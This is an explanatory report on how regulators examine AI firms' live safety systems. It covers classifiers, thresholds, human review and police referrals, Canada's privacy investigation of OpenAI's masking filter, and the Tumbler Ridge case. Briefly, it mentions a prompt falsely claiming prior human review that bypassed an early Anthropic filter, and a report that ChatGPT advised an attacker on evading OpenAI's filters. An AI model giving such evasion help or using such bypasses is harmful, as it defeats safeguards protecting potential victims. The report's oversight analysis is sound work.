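# Regulators' access to AI firms' live safety systems, and their reliance on evidence the firms supply

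## Live safety systems and what an outsider can see of them

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public surround the model with filters that check messages in real time, programs that search for patterns across conversations, and staff who review what those programs flag. A live safety system consists of these safeguards, and the settings that determine when each one acts, as they operate on real users rather than as described in writing or copied for testing.

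To find out whether a firm's live safety system works, a public authority needs scores, settings and review records that are mostly stored on the firm's computers. Unless a law provides otherwise, the firm decides who sees them. The authority therefore often works from self-disclosed evidence, meaning documents, test results, logs or incident reports that the firm produces and selects. To judge the value of that evidence, the authority needs to know what the system consists of and what traces it leaves.

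### One message through the system

A user might complain to a chatbot about a former colleague over several evenings, then ask when the colleague's office empties. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) publicly describes what happens next in ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published details of the records it keeps.

A safety classifier, or filter, first checks the message. This program scores text, images or other data for signs of a forbidden category, such as threats to others. OpenAI runs classifiers alongside blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Thresholds determine what action a score triggers. In a hypothetical system that scores from 0 to 1, a firm might block the answer if the score is above 0.95, and flag the conversation but let it continue if the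 score is between 0.8 and 0.95. Some checks run while the user waits, and others run later on stored conversations. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards lists these later checks separately as offline monitoring.

The message, the score and the flag remain at this point, and the firm holds all three. On consumer accounts, Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If a user deletes a chat that no filter flagged, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, so evidence of what a filter missed can disappear well before evidence of what it caught.

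The question about the office is innocuous by itself, and only the earlier evenings make it worrying. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which the company has added for such cases. These are short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs and that can be used in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, so an investigator who arrives months later may find the conversation but not the note that shaped the response.

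An escalation threshold determines when a flagged case goes to human review, leads to a ban or is referred to the police. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange in context, then dismiss it, pass it up for closer review or find a violation. OpenAI also holds the record of that decision. For its most capable models, Anthropic logs every instance in which an employee opens a retained conversation, in a form that reviewers cannot alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Such a log is evidence that someone opened the conversation, but not that they judged it well.

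If the reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, tries to find the user's other accounts and allows an appeal. The banned user is the first person outside the firm to learn that anything happened. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further under structured criteria, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The police receive whatever the firm chooses to send. If the firm decides against a referral, nobody outside it learns that it considered one.

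Child sexual abuse material is handled separately and more visibly, because US law requires firms to report it. OpenAI sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that reviews them and forwards them to the police. The reports may include the material itself and details of the user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. It also counts government requests for user data, but not the firm's own referrals of violent threats.

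An AI firm may not hold the monitoring data for its business customers. Under a scheme Anthropic announced in September 2026, customers can keep this data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic, but the flags go to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. OpenAI has a similar design in which it receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity. To reconstruct an incident at a bank using either arrangement, a regulator would probably have to ask the bank for the data.

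### What a filter catches and what it misses

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of real threats it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Suppose a million messages pass through a filter in a day and 100 of them are real threats. If the filter flags 90 of the 100, its recall is 90 per cent. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Reviewers then receive 10,089 flags, of which about one in 112 is a real threat.

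The firm could raise the threshold until the false positive rate fell to 0.1 per cent. Reviewers would then have little more than a thousand chats to read, but recall might drop to 60 per cent, and the system would miss 40 threats a day instead of 10. The better setting depends on how many reviewers the firm employs and how it weighs a missed threat against a stranger reading an innocent person's chat.

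An outsider who read all 10,089 flagged messages would find the 90 threats but could not work out the recall. The 10 threats the system missed are among the 989,911 unflagged messages, roughly one in 99,000. Finding them would require access to those messages and a great deal of reading.

Enforcement counts have the same gap. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the firm gave no baseline. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* provides a rough one, relayed from a Wall Street Journal investigation. At the time of an internal meeting in mid-2025, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. The 2026 figure, converted to an annual rate, is at least 25 times as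 high. A lower referral threshold, a better filter, more users or more users with violent plans could each explain the rise. The count doesn't show which explanation is right or how many threats the system still misses.

Mandatory reporting has so far not given outsiders a full view of these systems. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires OpenAI to publish yearly counts of its moderation decisions, broken down by type of violation, method of detection and restriction applied. OpenAI compiles the counts itself, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes its automated tools and human oversight in two general sentences. OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027.

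### A document, a demonstration, a test copy and the running system

An authority that asks to see a safety system may get any of four quite different things.

A document describes what the firm intends to happen. OpenAI's account of its review chain establishes that the chain includes human review, but doesn't give the number of reviewers or how long a flag waits for one. A demonstration, in which staff run the system in front of visitors, can prove that the system can catch a certain kind of message, but it proves little about other messages if the firm picks the examples.

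A test copy is a model with its filters in a separate environment, where the examiner chooses the prompts. The examiner can measure how well the filters work, including their recall on a set of prompts whose right answers the examiner knows. But a test copy lacks the conditions of real use, such as account histories, a queue of 10,000 flags, and reviewers at the end of a shift. Its thresholds may also differ from those in the product. An examiner needs access to the running system to find out whether and when a flag raised on a Sunday night reached a person.

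Anyone with an ordinary account can test the running system from outside, but a dispute from October 2026 shows a limit of such testing. Researchers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, an American watchdog, posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The Los Angeles Times reported in *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that only a handful of alerts reached the accounts registered as the parents' after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted up to an hour. OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute answered that it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand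 that the teen features were fully launched. Only OpenAI can check the settings on those accounts on the days of the tests to determine whether the alerts failed or had not yet been switched on.

Even a thorough inspection of the running system can be out of date the next day, because a firm can change a threshold without releasing a new model or announcing the change. OpenAI's rule for police referrals has already changed. In 2025 it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, published by The Decoder, reports that OpenAI judged that a user who later became the suspect in a Canadian school shooting had not met this standard. By April 2026 OpenAI described its criteria as flexible, to cover users who never mention a target, a means or a time, and said it keeps revising its detection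 methods and escalation criteria. Anthropic likewise warned that the effectiveness of its safeguards "may shift dynamically".

Changes to a live safety system are often improvements, but they are still a problem for anyone relying on an earlier test, especially if the firm does not announce them. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed six developers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models* and found that most were unclear about which version of a model was running and which filters came with it, so researchers struggled to reproduce results. A finding about a filter means little without the date of the test, the model version, the filter version and the threshold in force at the time.

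### How deep an examiner can look

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three increasing levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. The levels are meant for testing what a model could do in the wrong hands, such as help with a biological weapon. The paper ties them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks firms to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Much of this access concerns the model, but some concerns the filter. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

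| Level | What the examiner learns about the filter | What the examiner learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Its effect when switched on and off; its architecture; the firm's own performance figures | Its answers and written reasoning, including those of a version without refusal training |
| AL2 | How it responds to each prompt and each answer | The probabilities behind each word; behaviour after further training on the examiner's data |
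| AL3 | The filter itself, tested apart from the model; its thresholds; the firm's safety data and analysis of how well its safeguards work | Its internal states, which the examiner can view and alter |

At AL1, the examiner can compare the system's responses with the filters on and off. If the model answers a dangerous question with the filters off and the system blocks it with them on, the filter caught it. If the model refuses both times, the test doesn't show whether the filter works. At AL2, the examiner can see the filter's verdict on each prompt and, where the firm shares scores, tell borderline verdicts from clear ones. At AL3, the examiner can run thousands of labelled prompts through the filter alone and calculate recall and the false positive rate independently of the firm. Charnock and colleagues' list of possible disclosures places the filter's thresholds at AL2, but their summary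 of the levels withholds them until AL3.

None of the three levels includes logs from live use, reviewers' decisions or records of referrals. This omission is reasonable in a scheme designed for testing capabilities, but it means that an examiner with full AL3 access could know a filter's recall on a test set very precisely without knowing whether anyone reads what it flags.

### Who is asking

Three kinds of examiner assess AI firms' systems, and they differ greatly in their power to demand access. A regulator has legal powers. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has sole competence to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, as Harrington and Vermeulen note, and it can compel access to those models. A government testing institute has public money and technical staff but cannot compel firms to cooperate. Two examples are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center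 for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Both have attacked Anthropic's filters before and after deployment, in what Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* rightly calls a collaboration. An outside assessor is a private body, with no public powers, that a firm allows to examine its systems on terms the firm sets or negotiates. Harrington and Vermeulen describe developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens them less commercially.

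A body with more legal power does not necessarily have deeper technical access. Charnock and colleagues record that the two institutes have, by agreement, worked with several versions of the filters themselves. A regulator that sends a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, gets what the firm has compiled. The regulator's advantage is that it can order the firm to give a better answer if the first is unsatisfactory.

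### Why firms hold back

Firms have legitimate reasons to limit all three, most obviously privacy. In the example above, 111 of every 112 flagged messages came from people who had threatened nobody, so a regulator who read the flagged messages would mostly be reading theirs. Many business customers have also told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

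Trade secrets are a second concern. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out parts of its design. An assessor who works for several firms may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Deep access is a security risk too, because it makes a model easier to steal, and a version without refusal training would be useful to a criminal.

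The reason for secrecy most specific to filters is that knowing how one works helps people get round it. Government testers at Anthropic found that a prompt falsely claiming that human review had already taken place could bypass an early filter entirely. Until Anthropic patched the flaw, anyone who learned of it could have used it to get past the filter.

These reasons protect different things, however, and a firm that cites them together may be claiming too much. Privacy is a reason to withhold conversations, but hardly a reason to withhold the number of flags that went unread last month, which identifies nobody and would be of little use to an attacker. It is harder to decide whether to disclose a threshold, which contains no personal data but might well help someone trying to stay just below it. For such material, Charnock and colleagues point to methods that other industries already use,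 including temporary accounts, reading rooms on the firm's premises and logs of everything the examiner opens. They think these methods would probably contain the risk, though they would take up some of the firm's staff time.

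## Canada's privacy commissioners and OpenAI's personal-data filters

OpenAI cited security and confidentiality when it refused four Canadian privacy regulators access to its systems during their investigation of the company from 2023 to 2026. In April 2023, the federal commissioner's office received a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. A month later it closed that complaint and began a wider investigation with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four offices examined whether OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy law in building and running ChatGPT, and considered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models it used at the time.

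Canada's privacy commissioners published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. Its lawyers sent long written submissions describing the company's privacy measures and giving the results of its own tests of them. Investigators also interviewed several employees, some of them at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Between November 2023 and May 2024, investigators tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the federal office's laboratory, but only as ordinary users.

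The user tests found that ChatGPT showed its warning against sharing sensitive information only once, and that people without an account saw it after they had sent their first message. In one test the model wrongly named an academic as part of a research project, then gave the same answer when asked to confirm it. But the investigators could not have learned from any number of such tests what was in the training data, or how much a filter had removed from it.

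### The request OpenAI refused

The offices asked to access and examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI declined. The offices wrote that this left them "unable to directly assess the effectiveness of these mitigation measures". The measures were meant to reduce personal information in the text OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns of language from a large body of text. OpenAI said it had excluded some kinds of website, including adult sites, sites with pirated material and, for GPT-4, sites that compile people's personal details. It said it had also deleted duplicate text and chosen licensed datasets without extensive personal information. The offices' statement doesn't refer to the filters that run while people use ChatGPT, or to a newer masking tool that OpenAI described later in the investigation.

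The federal commissioner had powers to compel evidence. Section 12.1 of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for businesses, allows the commissioner to summon witnesses, compel them to produce records as a superior court could, and enter a company's premises. Obstructing an investigation is an offence, though the maximum fine is only C$100,000. The commissioners' offices describe a request to OpenAI and mention no summons.

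They don't explain why, but there were obvious obstacles. OpenAI is based in the United States, where a Canadian official has no right of entry and would probably need an American court's help to enforce a summons. OpenAI also disputed the offices' jurisdiction, partly because it had no establishment or employees in Canada before ChatGPT's release, so a summons might well have led to litigation before OpenAI handed over any records. Even a successful summons for records might not have let investigators test a working system.

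The federal office had faced a similar choice in its case against Facebook over the data that reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and it did not use its section 12.1 powers. Its counsel told the Federal Court that Facebook would not have complied or would have had nothing to provide. The judge dismissed the case in 2023, noting that the commissioner still had to prove a breach with evidence. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024, and the Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal in March 2026.

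OpenAI's refusal did not protect it from adverse findings about the old models. The company confirmed that it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children, and it had no tool at the time to find and mask private people's details in the pre-training data. From this the offices concluded, without needing to see the data, that it must have included sensitive information, such as medical details and information about children.

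It is much harder to establish from a description that a filter works. OpenAI reported that in an internal evaluation GPT-3.5 was 98 per cent effective at blocking private or sensitive information in its answers, and GPT-4 was 100 per cent effective. The offices noted that OpenAI did not corroborate these figures. They also found that the categories OpenAI tried to block were narrower than the law's definition of personal information, which can include opinions and rumours about someone.

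### The masking tool

OpenAI told the offices about the new tool in its response to their preliminary report, after they had finished gathering evidence. The tool is a safety classifier for training data. It finds identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, and masks them before a model trains on the text. OpenAI runs it on public web pages, licensed datasets, and user chats selected for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that improves a model's answers. For chats, the tool replaced another company's filter.

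The masking tool makes the model less likely to learn personal details such as a home address, but it does not check ChatGPT's live replies. If someone asks ChatGPT for a private person's home address, the main protection is the model's training to refuse such requests. OpenAI can also add a person's details to a blocklist after a successful correction or deletion request, and separate filters then check prompts and answers against it.

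According to OpenAI, the tool uses context to determine what to mask. It can mask a politician's personal phone number but leave the office number, and it can distinguish real people from fictional characters. If a text contains an opinion about a private person, the tool masks the identifiers that link the opinion to that person but can leave the opinion itself.

OpenAI gave the offices two sets of results. The first came from PII-Masking-300k, a public benchmark of roughly 300,000 labelled text samples (PII stands for personally identifiable information). After fine-tuning the tool on a small part of the benchmark, OpenAI reported that it caught 98–99 per cent of personal details (its recall) and had a false positive rate of 3–6 per cent. For the second test, professional annotators labelled 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts, and OpenAI reported substantial agreement between the tool and the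 annotators. A footnote in the copy of the findings from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta adds that the tool detected 25 per cent more personal identifiers than the old filter and cut false positives by more than 96 per cent.

The 25 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the old filter caught. If the old filter caught 60 of every 100 identifiers, the new one catches 75, but if it caught 76, the new one catches 95. The published findings don't give the share of identifiers that either filter caught in the chats.

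The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that OpenAI's filtering tool, together with the company's other measures, "can significantly reduce the risk" of private people's information entering the training data. It said this conclusion rested on OpenAI's representations and on an expectation that the company would keep implementing and improving the measures. The office's *Backgrounder*, a summary for the public, omits this qualification and states that the tool "significantly reduces" the private and sensitive information used in training.

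That judgment matters because the federal office relied on the tool when it considered whether OpenAI's data collection was proportionate, whether OpenAI could assume people's consent, and whether people had adequate ways to correct or delete their information. The offices had originally recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and discussion forums. OpenAI's final commitments don't include this, so the tool has to deal with whatever personal details those sites contain.

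### What 98 per cent recall would leave behind

Suppose a body of training text contains one million personal details. The tool would miss 10,000 of them at 99 per cent recall and 20,000 at 98 per cent. If its recall on real text were 90 per cent, it would miss 100,000, five to ten times as many. OpenAI told the offices that its datasets contain trillions of words, so the true number of personal details could be far larger than one million.

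The benchmark result doesn't show which of these figures is closest to the truth, partly because the benchmark is synthetic. On a real forum, someone might complain about "Dave from the tyre shop", then mention his divorce, then misspell his surname three posts after the complaint. A filter could do very well on generated samples and still miss much of this.

Fine-tuning on part of a benchmark can also raise the score, because the filter learns the benchmark's formats and what its labellers counted as personal. On a different test, OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a small amount of data raised a filter's F1 score from 54 to 96 per cent. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal. The starting score shows how poorly a filter can perform on a kind of text before anyone has adapted it.

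As with unflagged chats, the most basic difficulty is that nobody knows what the filter missed in the real training data. People could label a random sample to estimate the share of personal data the filter caught, but the offices do not report that anyone did this.

### The public version and an outside test

On 22 April 2026, two weeks before the commissioners published their findings, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that anyone can download and test, as devtake's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a 1.5B PII redactor* reported. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. The commissioners' findings don't name the masking tool, but it is probably the same model or a closely related one, because the description and the benchmark match and OpenAI's published recall for Privacy Filter is 98 per cent.

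If so, the "false positive rate" in the findings looks like the share of flags that were wrong, rather than the share of harmless text that the tool flagged. The filter's published precision on the benchmark is between 94 and 97 per cent, depending on whether OpenAI corrects for labelling mistakes, so 3 to 6 per cent of its flags are wrong. OpenAI gave the offices the same range. In a text with 1,000 personal details and 100,000 harmless words, 3 to 6 per cent of flags would be roughly 30 to 60 mistaken masks, while 3 to 6 per cent of harmless words would be 3,000 to 6,000.

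*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), OpenAI's technical description of the model, weakens one of the objections above. The released version reached 98 per cent recall without being fine-tuned on the benchmark's training portion, so the high score doesn't depend on that. But the model card also shows other limits. OpenAI excluded benchmark categories that its filter has no label for, so details of those kinds could not count as misses. It also looked for labelling mistakes by reviewing cases where the filter and the benchmark's labels disagreed, which would not catch a name that both missed.

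An outside evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), tested the released model on 32 datasets in 14 languages, without fine-tuning it. The F1 score was 0.86 on synthetic data from AI4Privacy, the group behind the benchmark OpenAI used, but 0.60 on customer-support text and 0.46 on synthetic medical and legal text. Performance dropped sharply on text unlike the filter's training data, especially in non-Latin scripts. The filter still clearly beat the two alternatives tested, one of them from Microsoft.

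These scores can't simply replace the 90 per cent in the example, because an F1 of 0.46 is compatible with any recall from about 30 per cent upwards, depending on how many flags were wrong. The version OpenAI runs on its own training data may also do much better, since OpenAI has fine-tuned it. But the outside results are good evidence that a high score on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on medical text or customer-support messages. Medical information was one of the offices' main concerns, but their findings include no separate result for it.

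### Why the four offices disagreed

All four offices found that OpenAI had broken the law, but they disagreed about whether it had fixed the problems. The federal office declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", which means that OpenAI's new measures and promises are enough if it carries them out. The office accepted that people now know more about how companies train AI models. It reasoned that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for its future models because the privacy risk had been significantly reduced.

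The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found the complaint well-founded and unresolved. Their laws recognise unstated consent only under specific conditions, for example when a person voluntarily provides information for a purpose. People whose details OpenAI scraped from websites had not provided them to OpenAI. A better filter doesn't change that, so the commissioners could reach their conclusion without deciding how well the filter worked. They declined to rule on later models.

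Quebec's office treated purpose, individual rights and accountability as conditionally resolved, and consent and retention as unresolved. It made no findings on openness or accuracy because of the wording of its law. It was more cautious than the federal office about the masking tool and the other new measures, writing that they "could sufficiently minimize" the impact of OpenAI's data collection.

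The tool's performance therefore matters most to the federal conclusion. Unlike its provincial counterparts, the federal office can make only recommendations, not binding orders.

### The case for the federal approach

The federal office's claim about the tool was fairly modest. OpenAI had not masked private people's details at all in the pre-training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even 90 per cent recall, which would remove 900,000 of the million details in the example, would surely be a significant reduction. The office's further view that the private information left in future training data "may represent a small subset" is weaker, because it depends on a recall figure that nobody outside OpenAI has checked.

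The alternative to negotiation was probably a long court case. The Facebook case was still before the Supreme Court when the OpenAI findings came out, years after the events it concerned. By then OpenAI had retired both models under investigation, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). A judgment about those models might have come too late to be much use, whereas negotiation produced commitments due within six months.

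The offices also did not accept everything OpenAI told them. When they asked for evidence that ChatGPT's statements about people were accurate, OpenAI pointed to an outside study that reported an error rate of 3 per cent. The offices replied that the study measured only how often models invented things while summarising a document, not how accurate their statements about people were.

The commissioners could have examined the masking tool without entering OpenAI's systems. For example, they could have written and labelled realistic texts in English and French and asked OpenAI to run the tool on them. This would not have exposed any training data or code. Once OpenAI released Privacy Filter, they could also have tested the public version in their own laboratory, although they had only two weeks before publication. They don't report doing either.

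OpenAI must now send the commissioners quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, until it has met all its commitments. These include clearer notices to users, data exports that are easier to read, controls on old datasets, and a test of a safeguard for the children of public figures. The last deadline fell in November 2026. None of the commitments covers the masking tool's performance, so they would not require OpenAI to tell the commissioners if a later version caught fewer personal details.

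## Canada's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI's police-referral system

In spring 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies and tests the safety of AI models, was negotiating to see part of OpenAI's systems. A minister had asked it to look into the company's safety measures after OpenAI failed to report a dangerous user to the police. The privacy commissioners were then finishing an investigation in which OpenAI had refused them access to a different part of its systems. A recent national AI strategy gave the institute C$50 million, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), but the institute has no power to make a company show it anything.

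On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Six of them died at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

### Two accounts

OpenAI explained its decisions mainly in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

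Mother Jones (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, described a debate among OpenAI employees, some of whom wanted to notify the police. The debate ended when company leaders decided that the case didn't meet the threshold.

OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed the attacker's second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reported that the attacker used this account until the day of the shooting, and that ChatGPT had given advice on avoiding OpenAI's filters. OpenAI found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

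It is still unclear whether any filter flagged the second account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported in late September that a journalist had repeatedly asked OpenAI and got no answer. If a filter flagged the account and a reviewer dismissed the flag, then OpenAI's human review failed twice. If no filter flagged it, a better referral rule would have made no difference to that account, because no reviewer would have seen it.

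### What OpenAI promised

O'Leary's letter followed a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February that disappointed ministers. Solomon was not satisfied with the letter either. He said he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out its commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. On 4 March he spoke by video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and announced several more commitments. The last two commitments in the table come from Solomon's account of that call, and the others come from the letter.

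| Promise | What someone outside OpenAI could check |
|---|---|
| A direct contact for Canadian police | The police can confirm that it exists and responds |
| Local helplines for users in distress | Anyone in Canada can test this with an ordinary account |
| Better referral criteria, developed with the Canadian government and experts | They can read the wording, but need OpenAI's case files to see how reviewers use it |
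| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI can show the accounts it caught, but not the ones it missed |
| Periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems | Dated records of each review, if OpenAI shares them |
| A second look at past flagged cases under the new criteria | The police can count the referrals they receive, but not the cases OpenAI reopened and left alone |
| A report on new systems for finding high-risk and repeat offenders | The government can read the report, but OpenAI holds the data behind it |

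OpenAI's promises about the police contact and the helplines are the easiest to check, but they have the least to do with what went wrong in June 2025. The promised review of old cases would be much more informative, because it would show how many people OpenAI had decided not to report but would report now. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm that promise when BetaKit asked about the call.

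The letter also promised transparency about reports to the police. But the count OpenAI has since published has no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) pointed out, so a Canadian official can't tell how many referrals concerned people in Canada.

### The Institute's access

It was never very clear what the Institute was supposed to examine. After the March call, Solomon said he would ask it to examine the report OpenAI had promised. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) described the government's plan as an examination of OpenAI's model. On 10 April Solomon said the Institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. These are different things. A test of the model could show how ChatGPT answers a violent question, but not what happens after a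 filter flags the person asking it.

On 30 April Solomon said the process wasn't finished. According to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026), the Institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", and the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. Solomon thought they were probably a little past the negotiating stage. The two statements may both be true if OpenAI had handed over its written rules by 10 April and was still discussing the software that applies them, or the first statement may have been premature.

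The Institute doesn't appear to have published a report by early December 2026, and neither it nor OpenAI seems to have announced final terms of access. The Institute may have advised the minister privately, as originally planned, but any such advice apparently did not include what the attacker had written. When Mother Jones described the conversations in September, Solomon said that he had not known their content until then and that they raised serious questions about how OpenAI had handled the warning signs (ABC Color, *Canadá cuestiona a OpenAI sobre chats de autora de la matanza*, 2026).

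By contrast, a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, told Global News that investigators had used all available legal processes to get data from online platforms, and that every company had complied (*Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). But their requests concerned one crime. Police investigating a shooting have no particular reason to ask how OpenAI handled thousands of other flagged users, which someone assessing the referral system would need to know.

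In April Solomon cited the access talks as a reason to wait before legislating, saying the government had to "first see what's in there". Waiting made some sense, because a law written without knowing how referrals work could easily set the wrong threshold. But it also meant that OpenAI could influence the timing of regulation by how quickly it agreed to terms. The government introduced a bill six weeks later, although the Institute had published no findings.

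### What the protocols would leave out

If the Institute received every written rule, it would know what OpenAI tells its reviewers to do, but not necessarily how they would decide a particular case. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff and leaders applied the same standard to the same conversations, and some of them disagreed about the result. The culture minister, Marc Miller, called the failure "fundamentally a human error". If he is right, the wording of the rule may not have been the main problem.

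An examiner could measure how consistently reviewers apply a rule by giving two of them the same 100 closed cases. Suppose each refers 20 to the police, but only 8 of these are the same cases. The reviewers agree on 76 of the 100 cases, but 68 of those are cases that neither referred. If they had chosen their 20 at random, they would have had about 4 referrals in common. For 24 of the 32 cases that at least one reviewer referred, the outcome would depend on which reviewer handled the case.

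The protocols also don't show how many cases fall just below the threshold. OpenAI's 200 referrals could have come from 250 cases that reached the final stage of review, or from 5,000. OpenAI would be referring four in five of those cases if there were 250, but only one in 25 if there were 5,000, and then a small change in the rule could send hundreds more names to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that company leaders met in 2025 to examine about 10 cases at this stage, but OpenAI has published no comparable figure for 2026.

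Returning users are even harder to count. OpenAI doesn't explain in its letter how its system detects banned users who return, or how often it succeeds. The company can't fully measure the success rate from its own records, because a returning user whom the system misses looks like any other new customer. Unless an examiner planted test accounts, they would have to search thoroughly for signs that a sample of banned users had returned, which would mean examining account data as well as rules.

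### Would the new rules have led to a referral?

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. This is plausible because the referral criteria are more flexible than in 2025, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

But OpenAI made the claim when it already knew what the user had gone on to do, and almost anyone who reads the file with that knowledge will find it alarming. A fairer test would mix the file, as it stood in June 2025, with others from the same months and give them all to reviewers who don't know what any of the users went on to do. Whoever runs the test would first have to change the recognisable details, since the case is now famous.

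The test would also have to count the other people the new rules would report, because a rule that referred every user banned for violent content to the police would also have caught the attacker. If the new rules picked out 30 of 1,000 such users, including the attacker, they would be useful, but if they picked out 900, the police would have trouble finding the dangerous ones.

It is unclear why the case did not meet the old standard. According to Mother Jones, the attacker later told ChatGPT that the first account had named a real shopping mall as the target but claimed that the scenario was not real. If that is accurate, OpenAI did not hold back for lack of a target. The greater flexibility about targets might then matter less than how reviewers judge whether users mean what they write, which the letter barely covers.

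According to the letter, OpenAI brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, but the letter doesn't include the date the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI had a rule under which, by its own account, it would have reported the attacker, but didn't apply it to accounts it had already banned. The second look that Solomon announced in March would address this omission.

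### What Bill C-34 would change

In April the government had not decided whether its planned law on online harms would cover chatbots. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which Miller introduced on 10 June, does cover them. It applies to publicly available AI systems that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, which almost certainly includes ChatGPT. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

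The bill would require firms to give a new Digital Safety Commission the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide when to call the police, along with the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. Firms would still set those criteria themselves. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, had asked for more, arguing that firms "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*).

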